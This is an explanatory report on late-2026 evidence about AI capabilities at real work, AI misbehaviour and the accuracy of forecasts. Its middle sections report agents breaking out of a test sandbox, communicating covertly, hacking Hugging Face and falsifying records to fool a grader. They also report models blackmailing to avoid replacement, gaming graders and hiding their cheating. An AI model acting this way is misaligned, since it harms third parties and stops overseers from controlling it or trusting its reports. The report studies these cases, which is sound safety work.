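A model can be dangerous without being superintelligent. One that cannot do a tax return may still be able to break into a hospital's network. Uneven ability might also be enough for recursive self-improvement, because AI research relies heavily on mathematics and programming, the fields in which models are strongest. Williams says that proving the Riemann hypothesis seems similar to the mathematical optimisation that makes models more capable, but that nobody knows whether the breakthrough will speed up progress.

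## How AI compares with people in trials and real work

Most benchmarks give a model a complete description of a task and use a program to mark the answer. At work, people often receive a vague request and have to look for missing information and satisfy a client or colleague. Researchers have therefore started comparing AI with professionals on paid work and measuring what happens when people use AI in their own jobs. AI beats experts in some of these studies and fails at most of the work in others.

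### Freelance projects

*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, October 2025) measures the share of real freelance projects that an AI agent can complete well enough for a paying client. Its authors include Alexandr Wang and Dan Hendrycks, who have both warned about advanced AI.

Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)* contains 240 projects from the freelance platform Upwork, such as 3D models, floor plans, animated advertisements and data analysis. The median project took a freelancer 11.5 hours and cost $200. An AI agent receives the client's brief and the same files as the freelancer. Three trained reviewers then compare its work with the freelancer's and decide by majority whether a reasonable client would accept it as at least as good. The automation rate is the share of projects that pass.

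The best agent at the launch, Manus, had an automation rate of 2.5 percent. Reviewers judged many of the failed projects amateurish or incomplete, though agents did better at sound effects, logos and written reports. By July 2026, Claude Fable 5 had reached 15.8 percent, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. In October, Scale Labs listed Claude Opus 5.5 at 21.25 percent and GPT-6 Astra at 20.83 percent, a difference of about one project. The best rate rose more than eightfold in a year, but the best agents still failed almost four projects in five. On the same date in October, several models scored about 99 percent on SWE-Bench Pro V2, a programming benchmark that Scale Labs also runs.

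Better models account for only part of the rise in scores. For the July tests, the researchers raised the computing budget from $30 a project to $50, or $150 for Fable 5, which costs more to run. They also added a second agent that criticised the work and sent it back for revision. An employer would make similar improvements, so the newer scores are a fair guide to what AI can do in practice. However, they overstate how much the models themselves improved.

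The index omits work that requires talking with a client, doing physical labour or waiting months to see whether the result succeeds. Brand and Burnham (2026), in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, argue that the index's tasks are so self-contained that even a high score would not show that AI could take over a whole profession. On the other hand, the agents could not ask the client questions or respond to comments on a draft, as a freelancer often can.

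AI agents did no worse on projects that take people longer. They could not do some jobs that a professional finishes quickly, such as transcribing music, but they completed in minutes some digital art and programming that would have taken a person hours. The time horizon assumes that longer tasks are harder, which holds reasonably well for software but not for this wider range of work.

### Office work

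To test whether AI could do its employees' work, Epoch AI had staff give six models 11 tasks, ranging from designing graphics to drafting short research articles (Mantell and Stewart 2026, *The Epoch Brief*, 23 October). Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra did best, with an average score of 65 percent (Hong, Burnham and Bye 2026, *We tried to automate Epoch*). This score is not the share of the job that AI could do, since an article that meets two thirds of the requirements may still need a person to rewrite it. Hong found in November that even the newest models fell short of the standard Epoch sets for employees.

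A much larger study, *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* (Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues, 2026), covers shorter pieces of work. Experienced workers provided more than 60,000 evaluations of AI's performance on over 6,000 text-based tasks from a US government list of occupations. The study examined whether AI suddenly masters a narrow group of tasks or improves gradually at many tasks together, and found mostly gradual, broad improvement. This is mildly reassuring for people who fear that AI will overtake workers without notice, but gradual progress can still be fast, and the study cannot show how AI will progress at work that isn't text-based.

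### Programmers' productivity

METR ran a randomised trial of AI's effect on programmers between February and June 2025. Sixteen experienced developers worked on 246 tasks in open-source projects they knew well. For each task, METR randomly decided whether the developer could use AI tools. Developers took about 19 percent longer on tasks where AI was allowed. Bowley (2026) stresses in *METR’s developer productivity research* that they nevertheless believed AI had made them faster.

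The trial is good evidence about those developers and the tools of early 2025, but poor evidence about December 2026. METR started a larger trial with newer tools in August 2025. In February, METR (2026) announced that the data from this trial were unreliable. More and more developers had declined to take part because they did not want to work without AI, and participants sometimes held back tasks they expected AI to speed up. These choices removed the people and tasks that AI probably helped most, so the trial likely underestimated the benefit. METR explains in its progress report that many developers had also begun to run several agents at once, which made it hard to tell how long each task took. Some readers concluded from the update that AI gave an 18 percent speedup, but Bowley points out that METR did not present this as a finding.

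METR then asked technical workers for their own estimates in a survey published in May (METR, 2026). The median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI. The median estimate was that AI made their work 1.4 to 2 times as valuable, depending on how the question was worded. Value may rise less than speed because people use AI for extras they would otherwise have skipped.

These estimates deserve some doubt. Respondents thought AI had already made their work 1.3 times as valuable in March 2025, while other developers in METR's trial were working more slowly with AI. METR's staff, who knew about that trial, gave the lowest estimates of any group.

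To avoid relying on self-reports, Epoch AI examined the public repository for Codex, OpenAI's programming agent, and asked three AI models how long an experienced engineer would need to reproduce each change without AI. On a small but growing share of days, a single contributor produced more than 24 hours' worth of such work. The models' estimates could be wrong, and engineers may write more code than a project needs. Still, together with the developers' refusal to work without AI, these results make it likely that AI now speeds up many programmers, though nobody has a reliable figure for how much.

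### Code that passes the tests

More code is useful only if a project accepts it. SWE-bench Verified, once one of the most widely cited programming benchmarks, takes problems from real open-source projects and marks a solution as correct if it passes automated tests. METR (2026) asked maintainers, the developers who decide which changes a project accepts, whether they would accept such solutions. According to The Decoder, four maintainers from three projects reviewed 296 AI-written contributions.

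Maintainers would have rejected about half of the solutions that passed the tests, even after METR allowed for inconsistency in their decisions. If the same proportion held for a model with a benchmark score of 60 percent, maintainers would accept its first attempt on about 30 percent of the problems. METR does not regard this as a fundamental limit on AI. The agents dated from mid-2024 to late 2025 and, unlike human contributors, had no chance to revise their code after a review.

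Automatic tests can also be too strict. OpenAI notes that developers often write a test to check one particular change, so the test may reject a different solution that works equally well. Benchmark scores can therefore be too low as well as too high, and no single correction will make them a measure of usefulness.

### Diagnosis

AI has done much better against doctors. In October 2026, Microsoft published a study in *Science* in which its system MAI-DxO and generalist physicians worked through simulated cases. Both had to ask questions and order tests before diagnosing the patient, which is closer to medical practice than choosing an answer from a list.

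| Cases | MAI-DxO correct | Physicians correct |
|---|---|---|
| Very hard cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine* | 83% | 36% (with reference materials) |
| More typical emergency cases | 80% | 47% |

The system did about equally well on both sets, but the physicians did better on the typical cases, so the system's lead shrank from 47 percentage points to 33, which is still very large. Generalists would normally refer many of the hardest cases to a specialist, so the 33-point lead is the better guide to ordinary practice.

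The study did not test whether real patients recover sooner. A doctor also examines people, notices when a patient leaves something out and takes responsibility for treatment. The result is strong evidence of a valuable ability, but a system that outperforms generalists at diagnosis is an expert in one field, as AlphaGo was. The title of Microsoft AI's announcement, *Building Medical Superintelligence* (October 2026), overstates the result.

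### Persuasion

Some accounts of how an AI system could escape human control assume that it would persuade people to help it. In *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (June 2026), Hackenburg and colleagues from the UK AI Security Institute and Oxford tested AI against people who persuade others for a living or in competitions. They found that AI was more persuasive than debate champions and nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations. The donations matter because people gave up money rather than just reporting a changed opinion.

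In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, a study of 3,160 people, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (November 2026) tested whether a chatbot could change people's views without their noticing. Whenever a certain economic policy came up, the chatbot covertly argued against the user's view. After eight weeks, opinion had moved by the equivalent of one percentage point. A single openly persuasive conversation moved it by 21 points.

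The chatbot could argue only when the policy came up, so people may have heard little of its case. A company that steered every conversation towards the policy might have more effect, but its users would also be more likely to notice. On present evidence, AI is most persuasive when it presents a sustained argument to someone who is paying attention. That supports warnings about AI systems that recruit helpers or raise money much more than it supports the idea that chatbots are quietly changing what their users believe.

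### Choosing research experiments

Recursive self-improvement requires AI to do research, which involves choosing experiments and interpreting the results as well as writing code. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) tested the first two skills, often called research taste, separately from programming. A model or a human expert described each experiment, and the same AI programmer, Claude Opus 4.8, carried it out and reported back. Every participant could use one advanced chip for up to 40 hours of computing.

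The eight tasks cover areas such as selecting training data and making models resist hostile prompts. Jaffe and Sherburn recruited 24 experts who had recently worked at places such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Oxford. They had at least two experts attempt each task and compared the models with the best human attempt. If the expert needed 40 hours of computing to reach a score that a model reached in 20, the model's multiplier was 2.

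Claude Opus 5.5 had an average multiplier of 2.3, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.15 to 4.37. An attempt cost $282 on average, compared with $9,123 for an expert. The best models' multiplier has doubled about every three months since December 2025, while the quality of their final results relative to the experts' has doubled only about every 14.6 months. These rates can differ because scores often rise slowly late in a project, so a model that is only slightly better than the expert may reach the expert's final score many hours sooner.

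None of the 540 final submissions that Jaffe and Sherburn classified contained a component that was new to the research literature. The experts' submissions didn't either, so this isn't evidence that people are more inventive under the same conditions. It suggests that models could do well on these tasks by adapting and combining known methods, which may not be enough for the discoveries that a lasting acceleration would need. The models were also less careful with evidence. The strongest experts measured how much scores varied between repeated runs and ignored improvements smaller than that variation, while Fable 5.1 rarely repeated a run.

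Jaffe and Sherburn acknowledge that research at a leading company uses far more chips and takes longer to give clear results. They calculate that if taste improved equally fast there, the median date for superintelligence in the AI Futures Model, a model of AI timelines, would move from mid-2030 to late 2028. They call this a naive extrapolation, not a forecast.

Research taste also includes choosing which problems are worth solving, which TasteVal does not measure. Anthropic tested a related skill by giving models 92 pairs of proposals for AI safety research and asking them to choose the better one in each pair. Claude Fable 5 agreed with the test's answers 60 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing. Anthropic estimates that human researchers agree 77 percent of the time. Models may therefore be better at pursuing a given goal than at judging which goals matter.

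### How much AI companies leave to AI

AI companies say their models now do much of their work. Anthropic says Claude wrote over 90 percent of the company's new code (Linford, 2026, *AI copyright shifts to live answers as Brazil halts Meta*). OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, said in September 2026 that GPT-6 Astra was at last the automated AI research intern he had wanted. Calling it an intern implies that someone more senior still sets the direction.

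AI can write a large share of the code without speeding up research by as much. Suppose that researchers spend 40 percent of their time writing code and that AI makes this part ten times as fast. Work that used to take 100 hours now takes 64, with 60 for everything else and four for the code, so the whole job is about 1.6 times as fast. Even if coding took no time, the job would be less than 1.7 times as fast unless AI also sped up the remaining work.

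TasteVal matters more for the warnings than another programming benchmark would, because people's share of the work would shrink much further if AI chose the experiments as well as writing the code. Running the experiments would still take time and computing power, and it is not clear from the companies' statements how close they are to having AI choose them.

### Effects on the economy

The gains that programmers report are hard to find in national statistics. In *The AI Boom's Two Engines* (November 2026), the economist Jason Furman estimates that building data centres has so far raised US output by about 0.3 percent, or about 0.6 percent including the effect of the accompanying stock market boom. The effects are small for such a large investment because most of the money goes on imports, which do not count towards US output.

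Building a data centre adds to output even if nobody finds the AI inside it useful, so Furman's figures don't measure how much work AI does. That work would show up as higher productivity, and Furman calls the signs of it "debatable and not large". Most executives in the survey that Cunningham and colleagues cite had also seen no effect from AI on their firm's productivity.

Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) estimates that by early 2026 Americans were getting $172 billion a year in value from generative AI beyond what they paid for it. That is roughly half a percent of annual US output. Official output figures leave out much of this value because many people use chatbots for free.

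*Work at the Frontier*, a November 2026 study by OpenAI with Upwork, found that demand for freelance services was shifting and that AI-related projects had larger budgets and involved more work. Both companies profit from such projects, so they have a reason to emphasise new work over lost work. But the finding fits the Remote Labor Index, in which agents could not yet finish most projects alone.

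### Why test scores and real work diverge

Some of the difference comes from how researchers design benchmarks, and some from the work itself. Hong and colleagues point out that benchmark designers often choose tasks to separate new models from older ones, rather than from people. Designers also prefer answers that are easy to mark, and developers sometimes train models for the test.

AI models lack some of the context that employees have, though this gap is probably shrinking. An employee knows what a client disliked last time and which old code colleagues avoid changing. A model starts without this knowledge unless someone writes it down, but agents can now search a company's files and use its software. They are also learning to ask for information they need. Scale Labs' HiL-Bench benchmark tests whether agents notice missing information and ask a useful question about it, and Meta's Muse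 Wonder scores about 80 percent.

Vague goals are still a serious problem. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring method on four of their tasks, Claude Opus 5.0's multiplier fell from 1.12 to 0.54, and the older Opus 4.5's fell from 0.14 to 0.06. With so few tasks, these falls could be due to chance. If they are real, vague goals reduce both models' ability by about the same proportion. Yet Opus 5.0 did far better without the scoring method than Opus 4.5 did with it, so models may become useful on vague tasks even if they always do better on clear ones.

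Even a capable model may not save time if instructing it and checking its work take too long. Suppose a person needs h hours for a job, spends c hours instructing the AI and checking its work, and has to do the job from scratch if the work is unusable. If the chance of usable work is p, using AI saves time on average when p × h is greater than c. For the median project in the Remote Labor Index, h is 11.5 hours. With a success rate of 21 percent, p × h is about 2.4 hours, so trying the AI saves time on average only if instructing and checking take less than that.

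Checking AI work may become harder as the work improves. In one architectural project, GPT-5.5 delivered an attractive picture of a bathroom that it had made with an image generator. The picture was supposed to come from a 3D model, but that model was crude, and a reviewer had to open the file to find out. The Center for AI Safety also tried an AI judge that it had adjusted to match human verdicts on older models. The judge ranked newer models in roughly the right order but overestimated their automation rates by a factor of two to three. Until such judges improve, people will have to do much of the checking, except in fields such as mathematics, where a program can verify each step.

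If Fable 5 had used its whole $150 computing budget on every project, each accepted project would have cost about $950, compared with an average freelance price of $633. The actual cost was lower because most projects finished within the budget.

Individuals are adopting AI faster than organisations. Stanford HAI reports that generative AI reached about 53 percent of the population within three years, faster than the personal computer or the internet. Organisations take longer because they have to change who does what, who checks it and who answers for mistakes. Software companies are furthest along, and METR could not find enough developers willing to go back to working without AI.

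## What AI systems have done against their makers' intentions

Loss of control depends on how AI systems tend to behave as well as on what they can do. In public debate, people use words such as "rogue" for four things: error, seeking a high score by forbidden means, lasting hidden goals, and the ability to escape human control for good. Evidence for one is often weak evidence for the others. The most detailed record of AI agents acting against instructions comes from an incident at OpenAI in July 2026.

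### The break-in at Hugging Face

OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company whose platform people use to share AI models and data, while taking a security test called ExploitGym. The test gives each agent a program with a known flaw, which the agent must exploit to retrieve hidden data called a flag. OpenAI meant the agents to work alone and offline, in isolated virtual computers. It had turned off the filters that normally block hacking to measure the models' full ability.

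The weak point was a shared service from which agents could install software. Agents discovered that they could also use it to leave messages for one another and reach the internet. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) and the company's technical report trace this behaviour to training runs in May.

| Date in 2026 | What agents did | How people responded |
|---|---|---|
| May | Left notes for one another during training; some reached the internet | An OpenAI team saw some of this late in the month |
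| 26–27 June | Gained administrator access to the shared service | Staff traced an alert to the test and its message board, but let the test continue |
| 4–7 July | Overloaded the service until it failed | OpenAI rebuilt the service, which erased the messages, and restarted its tests |
| 8–9 July | Set up a new message board and regained internet access | None |
| 10–13 July | Found exposed login details and broke into Hugging Face | Hugging Face shut the agents out on 13 July |
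| 16–21 July | Gained administrator access to a group of OpenAI's research computers | Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July; OpenAI noticed the agents on 19 July and disclosed its role on 21 July |

The staff who handled the June alert knew that agents were using a message board, but according to OpenAI, the leaders who dealt with the July outage did not know about the board or understand its significance.

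Inside Hugging Face, the agents started on one machine and gained administrator access across several groups of machines in under 13 hours. They copied four private code repositories and took login details for other internal systems. eSecurity Planet's *Rogue OpenAI Agent Hit More Than One Target, New Disclosures Show* reports that the agents took about 17,600 actions in total and used accounts on four public services. Hundreds of agents took part, although the headline mentions only one.

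### How many agents took part, and why

OpenAI let in three outside investigators, two from METR and one from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research. They spent six days at the company and studied about 1,300 transcripts, which included each agent's chain of thought, the text a model writes while working out what to do. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that about 1,200 agents used the message board and sent more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined the attack. Around 95 percent of the agents ran on a research model that OpenAI had not planned to release, and the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which is public.

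The trouble began with tasks that seemed impossible. The test had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved. Of the tasks that came up on the message board, 93 percent were among those 198.

Within hours, agents worked out how to calculate the flags without exploiting any flaw, and they could have passed by submitting them. But agents had read the published paper about the test and concluded that a grader would also check their transcripts and fail any agent that had not used the intended flaw. OpenAI's version of the test had no such check, yet the agents spent days trying to fool it and attacked Hugging Face mainly hoping to learn how it worked.

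METR examined 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. In their reasoning, 97 showed interest in the grader, 89 in solutions or other agents' attempts, and 21 in helping their peers. Most had several motives. Some agents that had nearly run out of computing budget volunteered for experiments that would probably ruin their own tasks but might help the others.

Many agents noted that the attack was outside their task, and some asked whether it was ethical, but these doubts rarely stopped them. One agent wrote, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." A few refused to take part. In another case, an agent asked the board whether it could email the owner of a data set for access, and a second agent vetoed the plan as manipulation of a real person. METR found between three and six agents that considered alerting a human, and none that tried.

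In about 7 percent of the transcripts, METR also found that agents had altered their records to misrepresent what they had done. All of these were small tests, and the agents' stated aim was to fool the automatic grader. METR found only rare and weak signs that agents wanted to hide from people. The clearest signs were at Hugging Face, where agents labelled harmful files as routine diagnostics.

### OpenAI's explanation and response

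OpenAI identified a main cause as reward hacking, which means getting a high score in a way the developers did not intend. In a well-known early example, an AI system playing a boat-racing game kept circling to collect the same targets instead of finishing the race. Other causes OpenAI identified were that the models kept trying impossible tasks, communicated without authorisation, and readily adopted goals from other agents.

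Training had encouraged some of this behaviour. In one training task, an agent had to recreate a piece of software without seeing the original. It broke into the place where the original was stored and copied it. It received a high score, which made similar behaviour more likely. During one training run that contributed to the research model, agents probed off-limits systems more and more often. The overall rate of unauthorised communication stayed about the same, but serious cases became more common.

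OpenAI also admitted that it had software to monitor agents' chains of thought but did not use it on this test. It estimates that the software's current version would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in. In a later experiment, adding the instructions and software that surround ChatGPT made agents over 100 times less likely to compromise computer systems. Ordinary users benefit from those protections, but developers often test their newest models without them.

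OpenAI locked away the research model and paused reinforcement learning, the stage of training that rewards successful attempts, on the models it planned to release next. In late August its largest planned run was still paused. The company now monitors all training and testing in which models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol use tools. It is also training models to stop when a task is broken and to distrust unauthorised instructions from other agents.

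OpenAI called the incident a "warning shot". One of the outside investigators also called it that in *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, and added that it might be the last one people get. *Pacing the Frontier* appeared a week after OpenAI disclosed the incident. California sued the company over the incident in November.

### What remains unknown

OpenAI and METR agree on the main events, and Hugging Face discovered the intrusion independently, so the basic account is well supported. The causes are less clear. OpenAI limited the investigation to seven questions and to events between 26 June and 13 July. METR did not examine how the behaviour arose in training, whether it was part of a wider pattern, or whether the agents would have done worse things in other circumstances, and it could not run experiments on the research model. It also does not know why many agents, including the leading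 attackers, stopped at the same time early on 12 July. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* lists what METR wants a full investigation to establish, including whether a developer's fixes would address the causes.

The transcripts were so long that the investigators had to use GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models involved in the attack, to read most of them. The model made mistakes and often accepted the agents' own view of their behaviour, and METR cannot rule out that it was deceptive. METR's findings about motives are therefore less certain than its count of messages.

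METR also had reasons to be diplomatic. OpenAI could remove confidential information from the report, though METR says that any removals important to the conclusions are noted. METR also admits that it worried about discouraging other companies from inviting investigators, and that this influenced some decisions about the text. A commenter on *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning*, a copy of the report on the forum LessWrong, called OpenAI's terms "extremely restrictive" and wanted investigators to have the access and independence of the US agency that investigates plane crashes.

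### The blackmail tests

Before July 2026, the most famous example of AI misbehaviour came from a fictional scenario. In May 2025, Anthropic reported that it had asked Claude Opus 4 to act as an assistant at an invented company. Emails revealed that the company was about to replace the model and that the engineer in charge was having an affair. Anthropic also told the model to consider the long-term consequences of its actions for its goals. The model tried to blackmail the engineer in 84 percent of runs, even when the emails said that its replacement would share its values.

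Anthropic designed the scenario so that the model could do little except blackmail the engineer or accept replacement. When it had more options, it tended to plead with decision-makers instead.

In *Agentic Misalignment* (June 2025), Anthropic tested 16 models from several developers in similar situations. In one version, Claude Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash used blackmail in 96 percent of runs, and OpenAI's GPT-4.1 did so in 80 percent. The behaviour was therefore not unique to one company's training. Anthropic said it had not seen this behaviour in real use.

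Anthropic also found that Claude used blackmail in 55 percent of the runs in which it wrote that the scenario was real, but in only 6.5 percent of those in which it wrote that it was being tested. This is a reason to be careful with reassuring test results, although it does not prove that recognising a test caused the better behaviour.

The BBC reported the May result under the headline "AI system resorts to blackmail if told it will be removed". The article explained that the company was fictional and the model's options were limited, but the headline left out both facts and made the result of one elaborate scenario sound like a general rule. The percentages are also easy to misread. The 96 percent is the share of runs that ended in blackmail in a scenario designed to test for it, and it does not measure how likely a chatbot is to blackmail its user.

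### Models that learn to please their grader

A model that is honest because its makers want honesty behaves just like one that is honest because its grader rewards honesty, until the grader starts rewarding something else. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, found a way to tell them apart. They made two copies of a model and trained each on a different set of invented documents. One set said that the grader rewards finishing the task and that OpenAI's leaders prefer honesty. The other said the reverse. Both copies were then given a programming task that they could finish only by breaking an explicit promise.

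The researchers did this with versions of OpenAI's o3 from an early and a late stage of reinforcement learning.

| Version of o3 | Broke the promise when the grader was said to reward finishing | Broke the promise when the grader was said to reward honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late version was much more sensitive to what it had learned about the grader. Across 14 programming tests, o3 also tended to side with the grader more as training went on, though the trend was stronger in some tests than others. The 9 percent looks encouraging because it shows the late version could keep its promises. But nobody knows what a model will do without a grader if it is honest only because a grader rewards honesty.

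These versions of o3 had received no safety training, so they were not the versions the public used, and o3 is now an old model. In December, vigji (2026), in *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, tried to repeat the experiment on Olmo 3, an open model, and did not find the effect. This was one person's course project on a different model, so it does not refute the o3 result, but it suggests that reinforcement learning does not always have this effect.

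### Why such habits spread in training

In reinforcement learning, a model attempts many tasks, and training makes high-scoring kinds of attempt more likely. If attempts with a bad habit score better than attempts without it, the habit can spread without anyone intending it. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues, some of them at OpenAI and Anthropic, provides a mathematical framework for measuring the pressures that make a trait more or less common.

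The developers of a model called Beam took a similar approach, which they borrowed from population genetics. In *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), they found that they could predict how a behaviour would spread from how common it was at the start and how much it improved the score. In a simplified version of this idea, the odds of a behaviour grow by a fixed proportion s with each batch of training:

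odds after n batches = starting odds × (1 + s)^n

If s is 1 percent, a habit that appears in one attempt in a thousand will reach half of all attempts after about 700 batches. A habit that appears in one attempt in a million will take about 1,400, only twice as long, so rarity at the start offers little protection during a long training run. If developers change the scoring so that the habit lowers the score, s becomes negative and the habit dies out. The Beam developers found that they could predict how changes in scoring would reduce misbehaviour.

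Van der Weij and colleagues predict that, for the same total computing power, more varied training favours strategies that work in many situations, such as seeking reward. If a company spreads its training over ten times as many kinds of task, a trick that works on only one kind gets a tenth as much reinforcement, but working out what the grader rewards can be reinforced on all of them. *Physics of RL* reached the same hypothesis, based on an earlier toy model. The prediction is awkward for developers because varied training is also a standard way to stop models from learning narrow tricks.

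### The sceptical case

A year before the July incident, Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues (2025) at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, warned that studies of AI misbehaviour could mislead. Their paper, *Lessons from a Chimp*, compares research on scheming (covertly and strategically pursuing goals that people did not intend) with attempts in the 1970s to teach language to apes. One of the best-known apes, a chimpanzee called Nim, seemed to combine signs into sentences. When Herbert Terrace, the psychologist who led the project, studied the videotapes, he found that Nim was mostly responding to his teachers' prompts and copying their signs.

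Summerfield and colleagues say the ape researchers attributed too many human traits to the animals, relied too much on anecdotes and had no strong theory. They want AI researchers to avoid the same mistakes.

The blackmail tests are open to this kind of criticism. A scenario that includes a secret affair and rules out most other options leads the model towards blackmail, much as Nim's teachers led him towards the right sign. Calling this "blackmail" also suggests that the model wanted to survive, but it may just have continued a story whose next step was obvious.

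The evidence from 2026 answers some of these objections. Hundreds of agents took part in the July incident and investigators could count what they did, so it was more than an anecdote. Nobody prompted the agents to attack Hugging Face, and their instructions limited them to the intended flaw. Højmark and colleagues compared two copies of a model that differed only in their extra training, so they did not have to take the model's written reasoning at face value. Van der Weij and colleagues have begun to supply the missing theory.

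But the July test was unusual because OpenAI left out its usual safeguards and gave hacking tasks, some of them impossible, to models it had trained to be persistent. METR mentions improvised message boards in incidents at other companies, so the communication was not unique to OpenAI. Nobody knows how often agents would go as far as a break-in during ordinary work.

Describing AI agents in human terms is also still open to objection. METR writes of agents' "excitement" and "altruism". The agents did write that way, but a model trained on human text might do so whenever it works in a group. Whether the agents had such feelings or motives matters little to the victim of a break-in. It matters more for predicting what agents will do next, because an agent that writes about loyalty to its peers in one setting may show none in another.

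### Error, cheating, hidden goals and escape

The press also disagreed about whether to call the AI in the July incident "rogue". Forlini (2026) used the word in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, while *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* said that "17,600 actions do not make a rogue AI". Whether the word applies depends on which of its four meanings one has in mind.

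There is plenty of evidence that the agents made mistakes. The attack depended on a mistaken belief about the grader, and more accurate agents might have submitted their flags and left Hugging Face alone. Agents also predicted computer restarts that never happened, and raised false alarms and apologised to the board for them. Better models should make fewer such mistakes, but that would not make them more obedient.

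The evidence that models use forbidden methods to seek high scores is also strong. It comes from OpenAI's training records, the July transcripts and the experiments on o3. Researchers also have a plausible explanation of how training produces this behaviour, which does not require a model to have any aim beyond its task.

Evidence of lasting hidden goals is much weaker. The July agents took their aim from the test and discussed it openly in their reasoning. In the blackmail tests, the researchers supplied the situation and encouraged the model to think about its goals. Højmark and colleagues cannot tell whether a model seeks reward for its own sake or to protect some other goal, because both would look the same in their experiment. They cite one case of deliberate concealment, from Anthropic's report on Claude Mythos. A model gained forbidden access to the correct answers, then handed in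 a worse solution because a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks". This shows that a model can hide its cheating, but not that it has a goal that lasts from one task to the next. A model that hid such a goal well would leave little evidence, so the lack of evidence is only mildly reassuring.

No evidence from July shows that AI can escape human control for good. The agents did escape their test environment, and OpenAI took 11 days to notice that they had regained internet access. The agents also rebuilt their message board within about a day of the restart, and on 19 July agents running on a different OpenAI model found tools that earlier agents had left behind and used them to regain administrator access. But to escape for good, a model would have to keep running on computers that nobody could find or switch off. The July agents depended on OpenAI's computers, and OpenAI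 could stop them once it knew what was happening. When Hugging Face cut off the agents' access on 13 July, some of those still running wrote that they would wait for the service to come back.

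## How well forecasts and expert estimates have done

Some public warnings, such as Coxon's and Hubinger's, include a date or a probability. No benchmark or incident report can confirm these estimates. But forecasters have made many other predictions about AI that can now be checked, and their record gives some idea of how far to trust them on questions that are still open.

### Eighteen months of forecasts

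In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, the writer Benjamin Todd (2026) scored 18 months of forecasts by AI experts, company leaders, the public and superforecasters (people with outstanding records at predicting world events). Superforecasters and the public underestimated AI progress the most. AI experts also underestimated it, but by less. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic, and what they expected within six months tended to take six to 18 months.

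Todd also scored his own forecasts. In August 2025 he joined a forecasting panel and predicted that AI would reach 32 percent on the FrontierMath benchmark by the end of 2026 and 97 percent in 2030. He was more optimistic than most of the panel, but the best score had reached 40 percent by the end of 2025 and 94 percent by September 2026.

He gives two reasons for his errors. First, AI progress sped up in 2024, and he couldn't tell whether the faster trend would last, so he often chose a figure halfway between the old trend and the new one. Second, he misread low scores. If a score doubles at regular intervals, a rise from 2 to 4 percent is as much progress as a later rise from 10 to 20 percent, but it looks like almost nothing at the time.

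A different group predicted benchmark results more accurately. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* covers 421 people who answered a survey from the AI Digest, a website about AI progress. Their median forecast for the FrontierMath benchmark at the end of 2025 was 40 percent, which was almost exactly right.

| Question | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath score, end of 2026 | 32% (Todd) | 94% by September 2026 |
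| Score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test, end of 2026 | 23% (Todd) | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Yearly revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic at the current rate, end of 2026 | $90 billion (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| FrontierMath score, end of 2025 | 40% (AI Digest survey) | 40.7% |
| SWE-bench Verified score, end of 2025 | 88% (AI Digest survey) | 80.9% |
| Yearly revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI at the current rate, end of 2025 | $16 billion (AI Digest survey) | $30.4 billion |
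| Americans who name technology as the country's top problem, end of 2025 | 2% (AI Digest survey) | About 0.6% |

Todd's "almost everyone" is therefore a little too strong. People who already expected rapid progress were about right on several benchmarks and too optimistic about one, but they underestimated revenue by half. Most forecasters, including Todd, were also right that AI would have little visible effect on national output and employment by now.

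The forecasts were furthest off in mathematics. Todd cites a December 2024 survey in which more than 1,000 AI researchers gave a median date of about 2054 for AI to solve an unsolved problem such as a Millennium Prize problem. OpenAI announced a solution to one such problem in September 2026. Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, was one of the few who foresaw that year's mathematical results, in a forecast that the AI critic Gary Marcus had called "pure fantasy".

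These misses are correlated. Most of the questions about benchmarks depend on a single trend, so a forecaster who misjudged that trend would get many answers wrong in the same direction. The scoring is good evidence that people underestimated AI in this period, but much weaker evidence that they always do.

### The scoring of *AI 2027*

The scenario *AI 2027*, by Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025), is easier to score than most warnings because it contains many dated figures. They later added a note that 2027 was their most likely year for AGI and that their median dates were somewhat later. A forecaster can think 2027 is the most likely single year and still think AGI is more likely to arrive in one of the years after it.

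AI Futures Project graded its own scenario in *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* (February 2026) and found that progress on the measurable predictions was roughly 65 percent of the scenario's pace. At that rate, progress expected to take 12 months takes about 18. The group had predicted a score of 85 percent on SWE-bench Verified by the middle of 2025, but the best actual score by then was 74.5 percent. It slightly underestimated OpenAI's revenue, which reached about $20 billion a year instead of $18 billion. Averaging all the individual predictions, instead of averaging by category, raised the overall pace to 75 percent.

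By August 2026, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead put it at 70 to 90 percent in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026). Their largest error was about how much public attention AI would get. They had also expected the Chinese government to combine the country's AI projects by mid-2026, but saw no sign that it had.

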